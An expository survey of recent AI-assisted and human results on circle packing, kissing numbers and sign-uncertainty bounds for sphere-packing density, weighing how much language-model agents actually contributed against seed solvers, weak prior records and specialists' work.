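The largest percentage gains in circle packing came from one of the cheapest runs. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* was tested on packings of 26 circles, 32 circles and ten sizes between 101 and 114. It ran for about eight hours on a home computer, and the calls to the language model, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $27.72. On the ten larger sizes it improved Packomania's entries by 2.4% to 5.4%. At 105 circles, the sum of the radii rose from 5.125967 to 5.401298. At 26 and 32 circles it matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but beat neither.

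In each round, the model received the best solver so far, a scoreboard and a list of ideas already tried, and wrote a complete replacement. A separate checker, which allowed no overlap, scored the output. However, the run's log shows that the simple solver supplied as a starting point had already beaten all ten records at iteration 0, before the first paid call to the model.

That seed solver relies on the fact that, once the centres are fixed, linear programming can find the best radii exactly. Circles i and j don't overlap as long as rᵢ + rⱼ is at most the distance between their centres, and each radius can be at most the distance from its centre to the nearest side. With the centres fixed, these distances are constants, so the constraints are linear in the radii, as is the sum to maximise. The search only has to choose the centres, which the seed solver did by improving many random layouts.

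By a rough calculation from the log, at least three quarters of the gain over the old records came from the seed solver. The ten old records add up to 51.81 and the ten new ones to 54.41, a gain of 2.59. Over all twelve sizes, the seed solver scored 59.39 and the final result was 59.98, so fourteen rounds with the language model added 0.59. Nearly all of that came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96, while the other nine cost $22.76 and added about 0.02.

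The model's solvers produced better packings than the seed did. They started from hexagonal layouts, which random starts rarely reach, and moved weak circles into new gaps. But the headline result of ten records for $28 mostly reflects how easy the table's existing entries were to beat.

### Where few people had looked

Eight of the ten "prior records" that the run beat were weak, and this can be shown without software. Any packing leaves gaps that can hold a tiny extra circle, so the best sum for 101 circles must exceed the best sum for 100. Packomania's entry for 100 circles, credited to Cantrell, is 5.261573. The eight records are lower than this, although they are for 101 to 109 circles. Anyone could have beaten them by adding tiny circles to the gaps in the listed 100-circle packing.

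A second check compares each packing with the area bound √(n/π). The listed packing of 100 circles reaches 93.3% of the bound. For 102 circles, the old entry reached 88.7% and the new one reaches 93.3%. The 5.2% improvement therefore brought an unusually weak entry up to the standard of the rest of the table.

The entries were also very new. On 16 August 2026 the table covered every size up to 100 circles and some above that, but it did not yet include any of the ten sizes. Someone added them within weeks of the run. Specht's page had disappeared from the web in 2012, and he revived it only on 23 July 2026. In between, the main public reference was Erich Friedman's list, which stopped at 40 circles and gave values to three decimals without coordinates. In 2020, someone trying to beat the record for 60 circles would have had trouble finding out what it was.

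New records came within days of the page's return. Everett Dutton of Gurobi, another maker of optimisation solvers, sent improvements for 26 sizes on 1 August. The same day, Specht used his own program to regain or extend the record for seven sizes, and Dutton regained most of those the next day. By 16 August Cantrell still held the record for every size from 2 to 23, but for only five of the 51 sizes from 50 to 100 (60, 64, 81, 90 and 100). Small packings have few possible contact patterns, so a good searcher in 2011 could find the best one. The number of patterns grows quickly with n, and an old record for a large n mostly reflects how long somebody had let a computer run.

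A record from early August shows this effect. Jason Liang of the company Cognizant had an agent built on Claude write and rewrite its own packing solver, and it raised the sum for 27 circles from 2.685350 to 2.685979, a gain of 0.023%. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes the old value as unchallenged since 2011. That is accurate, but it makes the result sound more impressive than it is, since the table was offline for most of that period. Meanwhile, AlphaEvolve and its successors had used 26 circles as their test case and left 27 alone. The last improvement at 26, from Wang's packing to the present one, was 0.0002%. The gain at 27 was about a hundred times larger, although the geometry is hardly different, because 27 had received less attention.

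The new 27-circle packing is a real discovery, with a different pattern from Cantrell's. It has a single larger circle on the diagonal, where Cantrell's has two equal circles on either side of it. The team then tested each version of the solver fifty times from different starting layouts, which few others have done. The first version, which cost $2.48, reached the record in 10% of attempts. About $12 of further self-improvement raised that to 14%. Cognizant interprets this as a gain in reliability, but with fifty attempts it is the difference between five successes and seven, which chance could easily produce.

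A few days later the agent produced a solver for larger sizes, and Liang ran it on every size from 2 to 93 circles. The solver beat the live record for 21 sizes, all between 50 and 87, tied it for 45 others and fell short for the remaining 26. Most of the 21 records it beat were only days old. The solver uses the linear-programming step described above, and the company says none of the solver's techniques are new.

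Above 100 circles, the table kept changing into the autumn. On 8 August, Specht had added a family of highly symmetric packings that he liked for their looks and described as far from records. One of them, with 221 circles, summed to 7.676927. *221 circles in a square* (Specht, 2026), dated 17 October, shows a packing that sums to 7.882258. *313 circles in a square* (Specht, 2026) shows an increase from 9.151684 to 9.400819 by 1 November. Both gains are about 2.7%, over entries that nobody had presented as good.

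A large n does not guarantee a large gain. *An Improved Lower Bound for Packing 203 Equal Spheres* (Peng, 2026) used ordinary numerical optimisation to improve Packomania's arrangement of 203 equal spheres in a cube, increasing the radius by 0.0003%. A fresh search might find more, but the listed arrangement, unlike the 102-circle entry, was already close to the best of its kind.

### What the agent contributed

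In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, agents developed solvers on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, and the researchers then tested those solvers on even numbers, with 60 seconds of processor time for each. The best solvers matched the records at both 26 and 32, sizes on which the agents had not tuned them. By November 2026, a coding agent could therefore write a general solver that recovers in a minute what took AlphaEvolve's successors most of a year to find. That is a substantial skill, and a person with no background in packing can now buy it for a few dollars. Matching 2.635983 is therefore no longer very useful for comparing agents.

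A tie at 26 circles may not show that a system found the packing itself. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that evolves its web searches along with its programs. For this problem, the system wrote a query for a file with the coordinates of a published packing that scores about 2.635977, so that its next program could start from a verified solution. Its score therefore reflects retrieval as well as optimisation, as does that of EurekAgent, which could also search the web.

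The larger gains are best judged against plain software given the same machine and the same time. The $28 run happens to include this comparison, because its log begins with the seed solver, which set all ten records alone. For 32 circles and the two point problems, the solvers provided the comparison and did at least as well as AlphaEvolve. Where nobody has run the comparison, the agent still holds the record, but the reason for its success is unknown. The agent in *Epi* (2026), for example, set nine records, three for arrangements of pentagons and the rest for equal circles in a semicircle, a quadrant or an octagon. These may reflect a strong search, but Packomania's index shows that its quadrant table was last updated on 4 July 2011, and a simple program might also have improved a list that old.

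## Kissing numbers

Records for circle packings now differ mostly in late decimals. A kissing number, the most equal spheres that can touch a central one, is a whole number, so a new record means at least one more sphere. If every sphere has radius 1, the outer centres lie at distance 2 from the central one, and two outer spheres stay clear of each other when their centres are also at least 2 apart. Seen from the middle, they are then at least 60 degrees apart. Only the directions matter, so the task in n dimensions is to find as many unit vectors as possible with

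xᵢ · xⱼ ≤ 1/2 for every pair.

The left side is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For unit vectors, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, and a value of exactly 1/2 means the two spheres touch.

Six coins fit around a seventh of the same size, so the kissing number in two dimensions is 6. In three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a thirteenth sphere could fit, and the first generally accepted proof that it cannot came in 1953, according to MathWorld's *Kissing Number*. The other known values are 2 in dimension 1, 24 in dimension 4, 240 in dimension 8 and 196,560 in dimension 24. In other dimensions only bounds are known, and the gap between them is wide. In dimension 11, the upper bound is 868. AI has tightened upper bounds too, though only for very large dimensions. In August 2026 OpenAI published an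 AI-generated proof that the kissing number in dimension n grows no faster than about 2^(0.3966n), improving on the 1978 bound of about 2^(0.4009n).

### Dimension 11, from 582 to 604

For about forty years, the best known arrangement in dimension 11 had 582 vectors. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in a 2022 preprint on highly symmetric arrangements, which also set records in dimensions 10 and 14. AlphaEvolve raised the dimension 11 record to 593 in 2025. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* presented the results as a contest, with three new bounds for the researcher and one for AI. Ganzhinov's bounds of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14 still stood in August 2026.

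EinsteinArena then asked agents for 594 vectors. Because a set either fits or does not, the platform scored the total overlap to reward partial progress. With the vectors scaled to length 2, each pair adds max(0, 2 − |xᵢ − xⱼ|) to the score, and a score of zero means the arrangement is valid.

Agents first refined a poor arrangement, then moved to a better one with an overlap of 0.156 and stayed there for a long time. On 8 April 2026 an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Later submissions kept the same 17,088 pairs in contact and only reduced the overlap.

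Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, found the platform's score awkward to minimise and replaced it with a sum of squares, (cᵢ · cⱼ − 2)², because a touching pair of vectors of length 2 has an inner product of exactly 2. It minimised this sum by repeatedly solving a linear approximation, which reduced the overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The spheres still overlapped, but the agent could now see that most inner products were almost exactly −2, 0 or 1. It rounded them to whole numbers and obtained a provably valid arrangement.

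People had chosen the problem, the target of 594 and the scoring method. According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), they also had to repair the verifier overnight, raising its precision to 80 digits, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic could no longer distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones. As with every record on the platform, it is unknown how much the agents' owners helped, but on another of its problems Together AI describes a student giving suggestions to Claude while the model wrote the code.

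People were also involved in the next stage, from 594 to 604. Bianchi and colleagues write that they "had agents build on their result". The same method reached 600 fairly easily and then stalled. An agent compared the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found that all of them contained the same 496 vectors. It kept those vectors, stopped requiring whole-number coordinates for the rest, and found 108 more to go with them. The platform had a valid arrangement of 604 vectors by 11 April, three days after the first jump.

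### How the 604 vectors fit together

The result is simple enough to check by hand. All vectors have length 2, so no inner product may exceed 2. The backbone has two parts:

- 16 vectors with a single non-zero coordinate, 2 or −2, in one of the first eight positions;
- 480 vectors with four non-zero coordinates, each 1 or −1. They use thirty different sets of four positions, with all 16 sign patterns on each set.

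Any two of the thirty sets share at most two positions, so vectors on different sets have an inner product of at most 1 + 1 = 2. Two vectors on the same set differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is at most 3 − 1 = 2. A vector from the first group and one from the second have an inner product of at most 2 × 1 = 2. The backbone has 122,760 pairs of vectors, but a checker only has to compare the 435 pairs of sets.

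The other 108 vectors use three perpendicular directions in the last three coordinates:

u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3.

The first eight positions form four pairs. Ninety-six of the new vectors are each the sum of ±√2uᵢ, where uᵢ is one of the three directions, and a vector whose only nonzero entries are ±1 in both positions of one pair. The last twelve are √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ) with i ≠ j.

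These vectors fit because the three directions are tilted away from the coordinate axes. A backbone vector that reaches into the last three coordinates has a single 1 or −1 there, and it uses at most one position from any pair. Its inner product with any of the ninety-six vectors is therefore at most 1 + √2 × 2/3, about 1.94. If the directions had been the coordinate axes, the figure would have been 1 + √2, about 2.41, and the spheres would have overlapped. Its inner product with any of the last twelve vectors is at most √2 × 4/3, about 1.89.

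Exact coordinates matter more for kissing configurations than for most packing problems. Thousands of pairs of spheres touch, so their inner products equal the limit, and rounding may push any of them above it. Computing more digits reduces the error but doesn't prove that the limit is met. Coordinates given by a formula, even one containing √2, allow an exact check.

Nobody appears to have published an arrangement of more than 604 vectors in dimension 11. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 25 September 2026) mentions later work by another multi-agent system, The Station, which produced exact arrangements, also with 604 vectors, and structural theorems. Tables can be out of date, and MathWorld's, dated August 2026, still listed 593.

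### PackingStar and the Leech lattice

PackingStar reached exact objects differently, through a game on the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between vectors. A table describes a real arrangement in n dimensions if it has 1s on the diagonal, no negative eigenvalues and a rank of at most n, where the rank is the number of dimensions the vectors span.

Each new vector adds a row of allowed values to the table of inner products. Once the table contains n independent vectors, the new vector's inner products with those n determine it, and therefore the rest of its row. The row is usable only if those remaining entries are also allowed values. In dimension 13, with six allowed values, there are 6¹³ ways to fill the first thirteen entries, about 13 billion. When Ma and colleagues removed the network that deletes unpromising rows, the search improved quickly at first but levelled off at smaller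 arrangements on all nine tasks they tried.

PackingStar improved the kissing numbers in dimensions 25 to 31, where the records grow out of the Leech lattice. This is a very regular grid of points in 24 dimensions, and its 196,560 shortest vectors achieve the exact kissing number there. To reach dimension 25, choose a subset S of these vectors whose inner products with one another are at most 1/4. Replace each vector u in S by two vectors, both with √(2/3)·u in the old coordinates and with √(1/3) or −√(1/3) in the new one. Three short calculations show that this is allowed:

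- Lifted copies of different vectors have an inner product of at most 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2.
- The two copies of one vector have 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
- A lifted vector and an untouched one have at most √(2/3) × 1/2, about 0.41.

The total grows by the size of S, so the goal is to find a large S. The best earlier subset had 488 vectors. PackingStar collected many different subsets of that size, broke up an especially symmetric one and restarted the search from a piece of it, which led to subsets of 496 vectors. These are unrelated to the 496-vector backbone in dimension 11. In dimension 31, PackingStar also found a better way to combine subsets. The new method lifts 42 subsets of 496 vectors, with three copies of each vector, and adds 126 vectors that lie wholly in the new coordinates, for a total of 196,560 + 84 × 496 + 126 = 238,350.

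*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) starts from PackingStar's arrangements and uses the slack in the third calculation. Lifted vectors never touch unlifted ones, so the lifted block can move a little. In dimension 25, the paper lowers the new coordinate from √(1/3), about 0.577, to exactly 1/2, which leaves just enough room for two more vectors, one at each pole.

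| Dimension | Before PackingStar | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 197,580 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 198,552 | – |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 201,567 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 204,522 | – |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 209,497 | – |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 220,442 | – |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 238,354 | – |

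The last two columns both date from September 2026. When Yang and colleagues recorded the public values late that month, the public value for dimension 25 was already 197,579, so they improved on it by one vector.

In dimensions 26 to 29, Takhanov and Yun rotated the whole lifted block by an angle that a computer search found, which gives its coordinates only as decimals. The proof still works because the decimals affect only pairs that do not touch. Rotation leaves every inner product inside the block unchanged, and the inner products between the block and the rest of the configuration stay below 1/2 by a small margin, about 0.00000002 in dimension 26, which error bounds can confirm.

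### Symmetric arrangements as seeds

Only seven of PackingStar's 15 records are ordinary kissing numbers. An eighth, 1,146 vectors in dimension 13, is a record among arrangements whose inner products are all rational, but the general record is 1,154, set in 1999. The other seven lower the maximum inner product from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, which corresponds to counting spheres that touch two, three or four mutually touching spheres at once.

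The clearest case of one record producing others is the problem in which inner products between distinct vectors can be at most 1/4. In dimension 12, PackingStar found several different arrangements of 81 vectors, where the previous best was 79. The most symmetric is a product of 27 vectors in six dimensions, whose inner products are 1/4 and −1/2, and the three corners of an equilateral triangle, whose inner products are −1/2. Taking one vector from each set and multiplying every coordinate of the first by every coordinate of the second gives 27 × 3 vectors with 6 × 2 coordinates. Inner products multiply as well, so five multiplications are enough to show that every pair gives 1/4, −1/2 or −1/8, without checking all 3,240 pairs.

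PackingStar built 405 vectors in dimension 20, up from 378, by repeating and completing the 27-vector blocks. Again there were several versions, and the most symmetric one extended to 567 vectors in dimension 21, up from 554. Ma and colleagues proved that all three sizes are the largest possible if the only inner products allowed are −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. It is not known whether larger sets exist without that restriction.

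The team then analysed PackingStar's data and found where the sequence comes from. They used a known symmetry group, the Fischer group Fi₂₂, to construct 142,155 vectors in dimension 78, and the arrangements in dimensions 12, 20 and 21 are slices of this construction. Mathematicians also reused the system's blocks to build a better arrangement for a related problem in dimension 18. The evidence that symmetric arrangements make the best seeds comes from a handful of successes among more than 8,000 arrangements, but the step from 488 to 496 is consistent with it.

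### Dimensions 49 to 61

In 48 dimensions, a lattice called P48p has 52,416,000 shortest vectors. For the dimensions just above, the only known construction had long been the obvious one, which adds a separate small arrangement in the extra coordinates. In 2026, Yang and colleagues, using their multi-agent system Qiushi Engine, and A. Kravatskiy, in a separate public repository, both improved on this by lifting, as with the Leech lattice.

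The recipe needs a block of lattice vectors with inner products of at most 1/3 and a pair of opposite unit vectors, u and −u, in the extra dimensions. It replaces each x in the block by two vectors with (√3/2)·x in the old coordinates and u/2 or −u/2 in the new ones. Different vectors lifted with the same sign have an inner product of at most 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2, and u itself also fits. Each opposite pair can carry one block, so t pairs give

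52,416,000 + 2S + 2t

vectors. Here S is the number of lines that the t blocks cover between them, where a line is a lattice vector together with its opposite.

Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, kept this construction and improved both parts of it. All the blocks are copies of one master block, which the symmetries of the lattice move to different places. A search enlarged the master block from 7,077 lines to 7,193 by removing a few lines and adding more. A second search chose copies that overlap as little as possible, since a line that appears in two copies counts only once. In dimension 61, the 577 copies contain 4,150,361 lines counting repeats, and 3,820,380 distinct lines.

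| Dimension | Opposite pairs t | Previous best | Kamenetsky, November 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 52,430,156 | 52,430,388 | 232 |
| 50 | 3 | 52,458,468 | 52,459,164 | 696 |
| 51 | 6 | 52,500,930 | 52,502,324 | 1,394 |
| 52 | 12 | 52,585,772 | 52,588,576 | 2,804 |
| 53 | 20 | 52,698,696 | 52,703,384 | 4,688 |
| 54 | 36 | 52,923,774 | 52,932,310 | 8,536 |
| 55 | 63 | 53,301,140 | 53,316,308 | 15,168 |
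| 56 | 120 | 54,085,392 | 54,117,390 | 31,998 |
| 57 | 153 | 54,534,176 | 54,574,792 | 40,616 |
| 58 | 255 | 55,893,422 | 55,960,474 | 67,052 |
| 59 | 302 | 56,505,668 | 56,583,474 | 77,806 |
| 60 | 378 | 57,477,123 | 57,573,374 | 96,251 |
| 61 | 577 | 59,898,694 | 60,057,914 | 159,220 |

The largest gain is under 0.3%, and the records replaced in dimensions 49 to 55 were less than six weeks old. Kamenetsky is unusually specific about who did what. He proposed the problem, the approach and the experiments. An AI agent wrote and ran the searches, prepared the paper, and wrote the program that checks the result. Kamenetsky then reviewed that program and the certificates.

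*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* (Lin, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude developed and ran the searches and wrote the exact checks. In dimension 38, Qiushi Engine had added 144 pairs of opposite vectors to one of Kravatskiy's arrangements. Lin represented the candidate pairs as a network of 8,386,560 points, with a line joining any two that cannot both be used, and found 6,855 pairs that can be used together.

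These arrangements are too large to check without using their structure. The one in dimension 61 has about 1.8 quadrillion pairs of vectors. Kamenetsky's program confirms that each of the 577 whole-number matrices preserves the lattice, tests the 26 million pairs in the master block, and counts the distinct lines. The general proof of the recipe covers every other pair. The program takes that proof and the number of shortest vectors in the lattice from the literature.

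A record's structure also affects how useful it is for building arrangements in other dimensions. Dimension 59 has eleven extra coordinates, which Kamenetsky filled with a 604-vector arrangement from dimension 11. Its vectors form 302 opposite pairs, and each pair can add up to 14,388 vectors in dimension 59. For dimension 60, he could not use the 841-vector record from dimension 12 because its vectors do not all come in opposite pairs, so he used an older lattice arrangement with 378 pairs.

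He could have done better with an arrangement of 840 vectors built like the backbone in dimension 11. It has 24 vectors with a single non-zero coordinate and 816 that come from placing all 16 sign patterns on each of 51 sets of four positions. Using its 420 opposite pairs in his formula raises the bound for dimension 60 by at least 84, even if the 42 additional blocks cover no new lines. If those blocks cover as many new lines as the later ones in dimension 61 do, the gain is about half a million.

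## Sphere-packing density and sign uncertainty

The density of a sphere packing is the share of all space that its equal, non-overlapping spheres fill, whereas a kissing number concerns only the spheres around one central sphere. Mathematicians know the highest possible density in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 8 and 24, and have only lower and upper bounds in the others. An example of a packing proves a lower bound, but an upper bound has to hold for every packing. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that a single function with the right signs gives an upper bound on the density of every packing, so an agent that only produces examples can prove an upper bound by finding such a function.

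### One function for every packing

The method uses the Fourier transform f̂ of a function f, which records how much of each frequency f contains. Suppose that f is a function on n-dimensional space such that

- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at distance s or more from the origin, and
- f̂(t) ≥ 0 everywhere, with f̂(0) > 0.

Take a lattice, meaning a regular grid of points, whose points are at least s apart, and put a sphere of radius s/2 around each. Let V be the volume of space per point. The Poisson summation formula, a standard identity, equates the sum of f over the lattice with the sum of f̂ over a related lattice, divided by V. Every term of the first sum except f(0) is zero or negative, so the first sum is at most f(0). Every term of the second is zero or positive, so the second is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore

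1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0),

and the density, which is the volume of one sphere divided by V, is at most that volume times f(0)/f̂(0).

For a packing that repeats a pattern of several spheres, the same identity gains a factor that is the square of an absolute value. This factor cannot be negative, so the argument still holds. The result extends to all other packings because repeating patterns can come arbitrarily close to the density of any packing.

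In one dimension, the tent function f(x) = 1 − |x|, set to zero beyond distance 1, works with s = 1. Its transform is (sin πt/πt)², which is never negative, and both functions equal 1 at the origin. The "spheres" are intervals of length 1, so the bound is 1, which intervals laid end to end achieve. In eight dimensions, Maryna Viazovska's function has s = √2 and equals its transform at the origin, which gives a bound of π⁴/384, or about 0.2537. A known lattice has this density. According to *Linear Programming Bounds for Fibered Sphere Packings* (2026), the method is exact in dimensions 1, 8 and 24 and is conjectured to be exact in dimension 2.

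Multiplying f by a constant does not change the bound, and rescaling x can always make f(0) equal to f̂(0). The bound is then the volume of a ball of radius s/2, so the task is to make s small.

### How soon a function can stop being negative

Jean Bourgain, Laurent Clozel and Jean-Pierre Kahane came across a closely related question in 2010, with number theory in mind. Take an even function f on the line, other than zero, with f(0) ≤ 0 and f̂(0) ≤ 0. Let A(f) be the distance beyond which f is never negative again. Neither A(f) nor A(f̂) can be zero, because f̂(0) is the total signed area under f and f(0) is the total signed area under f̂. Stretching f by some factor multiplies A(f) by that factor and divides A(f̂) by it, so only the product is meaningful. The sign uncertainty constant C is the largest number for which

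A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every such f. Any one function proves that C is at most its own product, so lower values are better.

The problem reduces further to functions that equal their own Fourier transform. After f is stretched so that A(f) = A(f̂), the sum f + f̂ is its own Fourier transform, is not positive at the origin, and stops being negative no later than f and f̂ do. Cohn, Dong and Gonçalves (2022) state the problem in this form in *Sign uncertainty principles and low-degree polynomials*, with C equal to the square of the smallest possible A(f) among functions with f = f̂.

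A lower bound on C requires an argument about all functions, but a short one gives a crude bound. Let M be the total area under |f|. The signed area is zero or less, so at least half of M comes from places where f is negative, which all lie between −A and A. A function never exceeds the area under the absolute value of its transform, so |f| ≤ M everywhere. The negative part therefore has area at most 2A · M, which gives A ≥ 1/4 and C ≥ 1/16. *Hermite polynomials, linear flows on the torus, and an uncertainty principle* (2016) improved this to A ≥ 0.45, or C ≥ 0.2025, and gave a function with A of about 0.594, so C ≤ 0.353.

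The density problem is closely related to this one. Given a Cohn–Elkies function f with f(0) = f̂(0), let g = f̂ − f. The transform of g is −g, g vanishes at the origin, and g ≥ 0 beyond distance s because f̂ ≥ 0 and f ≤ 0 there. So every such f gives a solution to a sign problem in which the transform flips the function's sign instead of preserving it. *New Sign Uncertainty Principles* (2020) credits Cohn and Felipe Gonçalves with discovering this second uncertainty principle and its link to sphere packing.

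### Searching with Hermite polynomials

Searching over all functions is hopeless, so people fix a family. The Hermite polynomials H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on have a convenient property: the function Hₙ(√(2π)·x)·e^(−πx²) keeps its shape under the Fourier transform and only picks up a factor, which is 1 when n is a multiple of 4. Any combination of H₀, H₄, H₈ and so on, multiplied by the bell curve, is therefore its own transform automatically. The bell curve is always positive, so the polynomial alone decides the sign. If its last sign change is at z = r, where z = √(2π)·x, then A = r/√(2π) and

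C ≤ r²/(2π).

The smallest case uses H₀(z) = 1 and H₄(z) = 16z⁴ − 48z² + 12. The combination H₄ − 12H₀ = 16z²(z² − 3) is zero at the origin and has its last sign change at z = √3, so C ≤ 3/(2π) ≈ 0.4775. The same calculation in d dimensions gives (d + 2)/(2π), the general bound that Bourgain, Clozel and Kahane found.

Adding H₈ and H₁₂ gave the 2016 function, whose bound to four digits is 0.3523. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.3521, with coefficients of 0.32925, −0.01159 and −0.000089216 on H₀, H₄ and H₈. The condition at the origin fixes the fourth coefficient. Flipping the overall sign and writing w for z², the polynomial is w times

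0.000248w⁵ − 0.00819w⁴ + 0.115w³ − 0.749w² + 2.190w − 2.239.

This changes sign for the last time near w = 2.2123, which gives a bound of 2.2123/(2π) ≈ 0.3521. Near w = 5.02 it comes down almost to zero and goes back up. If a rounding error pushed it slightly below zero there, the last sign change would move to that point and the bound would be about 0.80. All good functions for this problem nearly touch zero like this, and better functions do so at more points, so a verifier that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic is unreliable.

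AlphaEvolve had retuned the coefficients of a known four-term formula. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another agent, then reported a bound of 0.3520991044160562 with the same formula, improving on AlphaEvolve's 0.3520991044225273 by about eighteen parts in a trillion. Two searches that agree this closely have almost certainly found the best four-term function, so a better bound has to come from more terms. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* used up to eight terms before numerical instability prevented adding more. It also rescaled the polynomials so that their leading coefficients were all 1, which makes the numbers easier to search over.

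### What specialists already held

The real record in May 2025 was much lower than 0.3523. Cohn and Gonçalves had obtained 0.32831 in a paper available by 2020, using Laguerre polynomials, which are closely related to Hermite polynomials and work in every dimension. The gap between the baseline and their value was more than a hundred times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement. Cohn, David de Laat and Gonçalves have since announced 0.3102, in work that was still unpublished when Georgiev and colleagues mentioned it in November 2025.

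The later AlphaEvolve paper lists all of these values and reports a second attempt. The researchers prompted the agent to choose the polynomial's double roots, where it touches zero without crossing, and then solved for the coefficients.

| Upper bound on C | Who | How |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3523 | the 2016 paper | four Hermite terms |
| 0.32831 | Cohn and Gonçalves | Laguerre polynomials |
| 0.3521 | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | four Hermite terms, retuned |
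| 0.32831 to 0.32784 | AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 6 to 10 double roots |
| 0.324228 | AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 11 double roots |
| 0.321591 | AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 12 double roots |
| 0.3102 | Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves | announced, unpublished |

The AlphaEvolve rows improve unevenly. Going from six double roots to ten lowers the bound by less than 0.0005 in total, but the eleventh lowers it by 0.0036 and the twelfth by another 0.0026. In the eleven-root row, seven of the roots are round numbers (3.5, 5.5, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50). The search may have found a better pattern of contacts, since bounds of this kind can fall in jumps, or the drop may be a numerical error of the sort described above. Georgiev and colleagues used both a fast verifier, which they call leaky, and a slow one that works in exact fractions, but they do not say which one checked each row. Anyone who relies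 on 0.321591 should recompute it exactly, which needs only the twelve printed roots.

In *NeuralCert*, Roeling (2026) did this kind of exact work for a slightly weaker bound. The project began with neural networks that proposed functions. They stalled at a radius of 0.578532, worse than the published 0.572990, and the runs that seemed to improve further involved systems of equations so sensitive to rounding that no digit of the answer was reliable. Roeling then dropped the networks and went back to the formulas. Once a point is fixed, the requirements that the polynomial vanish at the origin and be non-negative everywhere beyond that point are both linear in the coefficients. Standard linear programming software can therefore determine whether a suitable polynomial exists, and repeatedly halving the interval of candidate points finds the smallest one that works.

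With polynomials of degree 38, the method reached a radius of 0.5725887, which gives C ≤ 0.327858 when squared. Roeling converted the polynomial to exact fractions and confirmed, by exact factorisation and a classical procedure for counting real roots, that it never becomes negative beyond that radius. The radius improves on the published 0.572990, as Roeling says, but it agrees to five digits with the value AlphaEvolve had reached ten months earlier with nine double roots, and it is slightly above AlphaEvolve's ten-root value. Roeling's contribution is therefore the exact certificate for the bound.

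If the announced result holds, the constant lies between 0.2025 and 0.3102. The best published values come from the last two AlphaEvolve rows, which are unusually low. No agent has beaten the specialists. Georgiev and colleagues point out that their approach may not do so, because the extremal function the specialists propose does not seem smooth enough for a polynomial times a bell curve to match it well. They also note that an efficient conventional algorithm already exists for this search, though it takes a lot of computation at high degree. Roeling's reformulation relies on the same algorithm. Because that algorithm exists, the polynomial version is a weak test of what an agent contributes.

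The exact answer is known only in dimension 12, where the smallest radius is √2 (Ismoilov, 2026, *Sharp sign uncertainty for trigonometric polynomials*). For larger dimensions, progress in 2026 came from theory. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) proves a new upper bound in every dimension divisible by 4. The bound recovers √2 in dimension 12 and improves on (d + 2)/(2π) from dimension 52 upward.

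### Upper bounds on density in dimensions 4 to 16

AlphaEvolve also searched for Cohn–Elkies functions directly. It matched the 2003 bounds to four digits in lower dimensions and improved on them in higher ones. Georgiev and colleagues do not claim a new state of the art, because stronger methods have appeared since 2003.

The three-point method gives the strongest bounds in low dimensions. The Cohn–Elkies argument uses only pairs of spheres, so it loses information, because distances that are possible for each pair separately may be impossible together. In 2022 Cohn, de Laat and Andrew Salmon added a second function, which takes the positions of two spheres relative to a third. The sign conditions now apply to all triples of non-overlapping spheres, out to some cut-off distance.

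A computer can't test infinitely many triples, so it proves the conditions algebraically. Some expressions, such as |a − b|² minus the square of the minimum distance, are never negative when the spheres don't overlap. If the quantity that must not be negative can be written as a sum of such expressions, each multiplied by a sum of squares, the condition holds for all such triples. Finding the squares is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of linear programming in which the unknowns are matrices. Someone has to choose beforehand which products of expressions to include. Adding products may improve the bound and can't worsen it, but it makes the program bigger, and one program can take days to solve.

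In December 2025, Tutunov, Maraval and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and University College London described an agent that makes this choice, in *Model-Based and Sample-Efficient AI-Assisted Math Discovery in Sphere Packing*. They designed it for a setting that allows few trials, so it works quite differently from AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites code. A statistical model predicts which minimum distance and cut-off are worth trying next. A tree search, like those in game-playing programs, then assembles products from seven basic expressions. The solver returns a bound, which the agent uses to update its predictions for the next round.

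| Dimension | Cohn–Elkies | Three-point, 2022 | Agent, 2025 | Gain over 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64771 | 0.63610733 | 0.63610277 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.52498 | 0.51264513 | 0.5122645 | 0.074% |
| 6 | 0.41767 | 0.41030328 | 0.4102905 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 0.32746 | 0.32114711 | 0.32111475 | 0.010% |
| 9 | 0.19456 | 0.19112042 | 0.19099063 | 0.068% |
| 10 | 0.14759 | 0.14341009 | 0.14340271 | 0.005% |
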